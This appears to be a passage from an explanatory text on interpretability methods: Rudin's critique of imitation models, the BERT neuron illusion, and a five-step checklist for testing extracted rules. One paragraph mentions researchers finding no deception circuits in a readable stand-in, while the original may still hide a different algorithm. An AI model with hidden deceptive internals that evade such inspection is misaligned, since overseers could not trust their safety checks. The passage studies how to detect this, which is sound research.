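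Rudin adds that even a nearly perfect imitation may use the wrong features. Most models that predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again use age and criminal history but not race. Because race correlates with both, the rule "predicted to be arrested because they are black" could match such a model's predictions well and still misdescribe how it makes them. Rudin thinks the news organisation ProPublica made this mistake with COMPAS, a commercial risk score. It fitted a linear model that included race and concluded that COMPAS depended on race, which Rudin considers unproven. Rudin would call such imitations "summaries of predictions" instead of explanations, and would rather use readable models from the start.

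The first half of Rudin's argument applies to rules that reproduce a decision. Vidal and Ferry describe an algorithm that converts a collection of decision trees into a single tree that gives the same answer for every input. This explanation could replace the original. But many rules about language models predict something else, such as whether the model will get a sum right. People could use a perfect rule of that kind to decide when to rely on the model, but not to do the sum.

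The second half is convincing when someone has to rely on an explanation of their own case. A prisoner who gets a false explanation for being refused parole may have no way to discover the error. An auditor looking for faults can test the explanation. Suppose a rule covers only 2% of loan applications but predicts that the model will reject nearly all of them for a suspicious reason. The auditor can edit those applications and run the model again, so a false lead wastes only a few tests. Sovrano proposes using extracted rules this way, which doesn't require them to describe the whole model.

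Partial explanations are much less useful for showing that a model is safe. *Understanding AI from the Inside* considers a case where researchers find no deception circuits in a readable stand-in for a model. They can't conclude that the original is safe, because the two may produce the same outputs with different internal algorithms.

Rudin's preferred solution also works better for some tasks than others. A set of three rules about age and past crimes predicts rearrest as accurately as COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. No comparably readable model can replace a large language model on open-ended text. Vidal and Ferry describe a compromise in which a readable rule decides the cases it covers and the complicated model decides the rest. The rule is a faithful explanation wherever it applies because it makes the decision, and its coverage shows how many decisions people can understand.

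### When the clearest examples mislead

A rule about neurons can also be wrong because people have misnamed the neurons. Researchers often name a neuron by reading the passages that activate it most strongly. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) tried this in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* with sentences from four sources, treating each entry in the final vector that BERT computes for a sentence as a neuron.

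The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. The Wikipedia sentences that most activated it began with a date and described historical events. The sentences from novels described someone taking an object out of a briefcase, pocket or coat. A researcher who used only one of these sources would have found a clear meaning for the neuron and had no reason to doubt it.

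Neuron 221 was not unusual, as the neurons had an average of 2.5 different patterns across the four sources. Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top examples or random ones. Both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, but for only 4 of 29 random sets. They also both found one for 27 of 33 random directions, which mix all the neurons in arbitrary proportions. A clear pattern in the top examples is therefore weak evidence that a neuron has a special role.

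This happens partly because BERT gives similar sentences similar vectors, so the sentences furthest out in any direction tend to resemble each other. The sentences from each source also occupy their own region, so the furthest sentences differ from one source to another. People also vary in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns for 40 directions, while another reported 40 patterns for 25 directions.

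Some neurons had a consistent meaning. Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted sentences into five groups by each neuron's activation and checked whether each word became steadily more or less common from one group to the next. For about 1.6% of word-neuron pairs, there was a steady trend in the same direction in all four sources. A steady trend would occur by chance 1.7% of the time in a single source, and far less often in all four. They recommend testing every interpretation on several data sets.

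A rule can predict a model's behaviour perfectly even when its English translation is false. The predicate "neuron 221 is above 0.5" holds for the same inputs whatever anyone calls it, so measuring the rule's fidelity can't reveal that the name is wrong.

### A checklist for testing rules

Five checks help to catch these failures:

1. Test the rule on held-out data and then on data from a different source. Held-out messages can reveal a rule that fits only the sample. But if "asap" and deadlines always occur together in one company's messages, only messages from elsewhere can separate them. The names of neurons need the same test, using moderate activations as well as the strongest ones.

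2. Compare the rule with a majority baseline, which always guesses the model's most common answer, and with a cheap alternative. When Chlenski and colleagues used Qwen to find the sentence that most influenced GPT-4o, chance would have given a success rate of 29% on the prompts that suited Qwen best. Simply counting shared words achieved most of Qwen's improvement over that, without a second language model.

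3. Run a permuted-rule control. This means shuffling the behaviour labels among the inputs, so that any link to the predicates is accidental, and repeating the whole search. If the real rule scores higher than the best rule from each of 99 shuffled runs, the probability of that happening by luck is 1 in 100. Shuffled scores are not always near zero. The r² between two models' deletion effects was 0.175 after Chlenski and colleagues shuffled them, compared with a median of 0.451 for the real effects. A random control should also match the real explanation in size. Mahale's circuits seemed less consistent than random ones overall, with 73.2% of pairs disagreeing against 67.7%. Among circuits of equal size, the figures were 27.5% and 42.3%. The overall comparison was misleading because large random circuits all received the same description.

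4. Plant a rule and check that the method finds it. It is also worth planting a decoy, a property that accompanies the behaviour but has no effect on it, and checking that the method rejects it. Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small transformers to copy from the prompt after one cue and to answer from memory after another. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the two rules used different components, and their method detected the difference. Otherwise, their failure to find real differences between rare and common tokens could have meant that the method was too weak. Planted rules are usually simpler than natural ones, so passing this test doesn't guarantee success on a real model.

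5. Write down the predictions before intervening. They should specify which outputs will change, in what direction and by how much, which will stay the same, and what result would count against the rule. Someone who tests 20 independent useless predictions, each with a 5% chance of succeeding by luck, has a 64% chance of at least one success. Mahale set the thresholds in advance and drafted two abstracts, one for each possible outcome. One of the registered hypotheses, that the circuits' consistency would be indistinguishable from that of random circuits, turned out to be false, and Mahale reported it as rejected.
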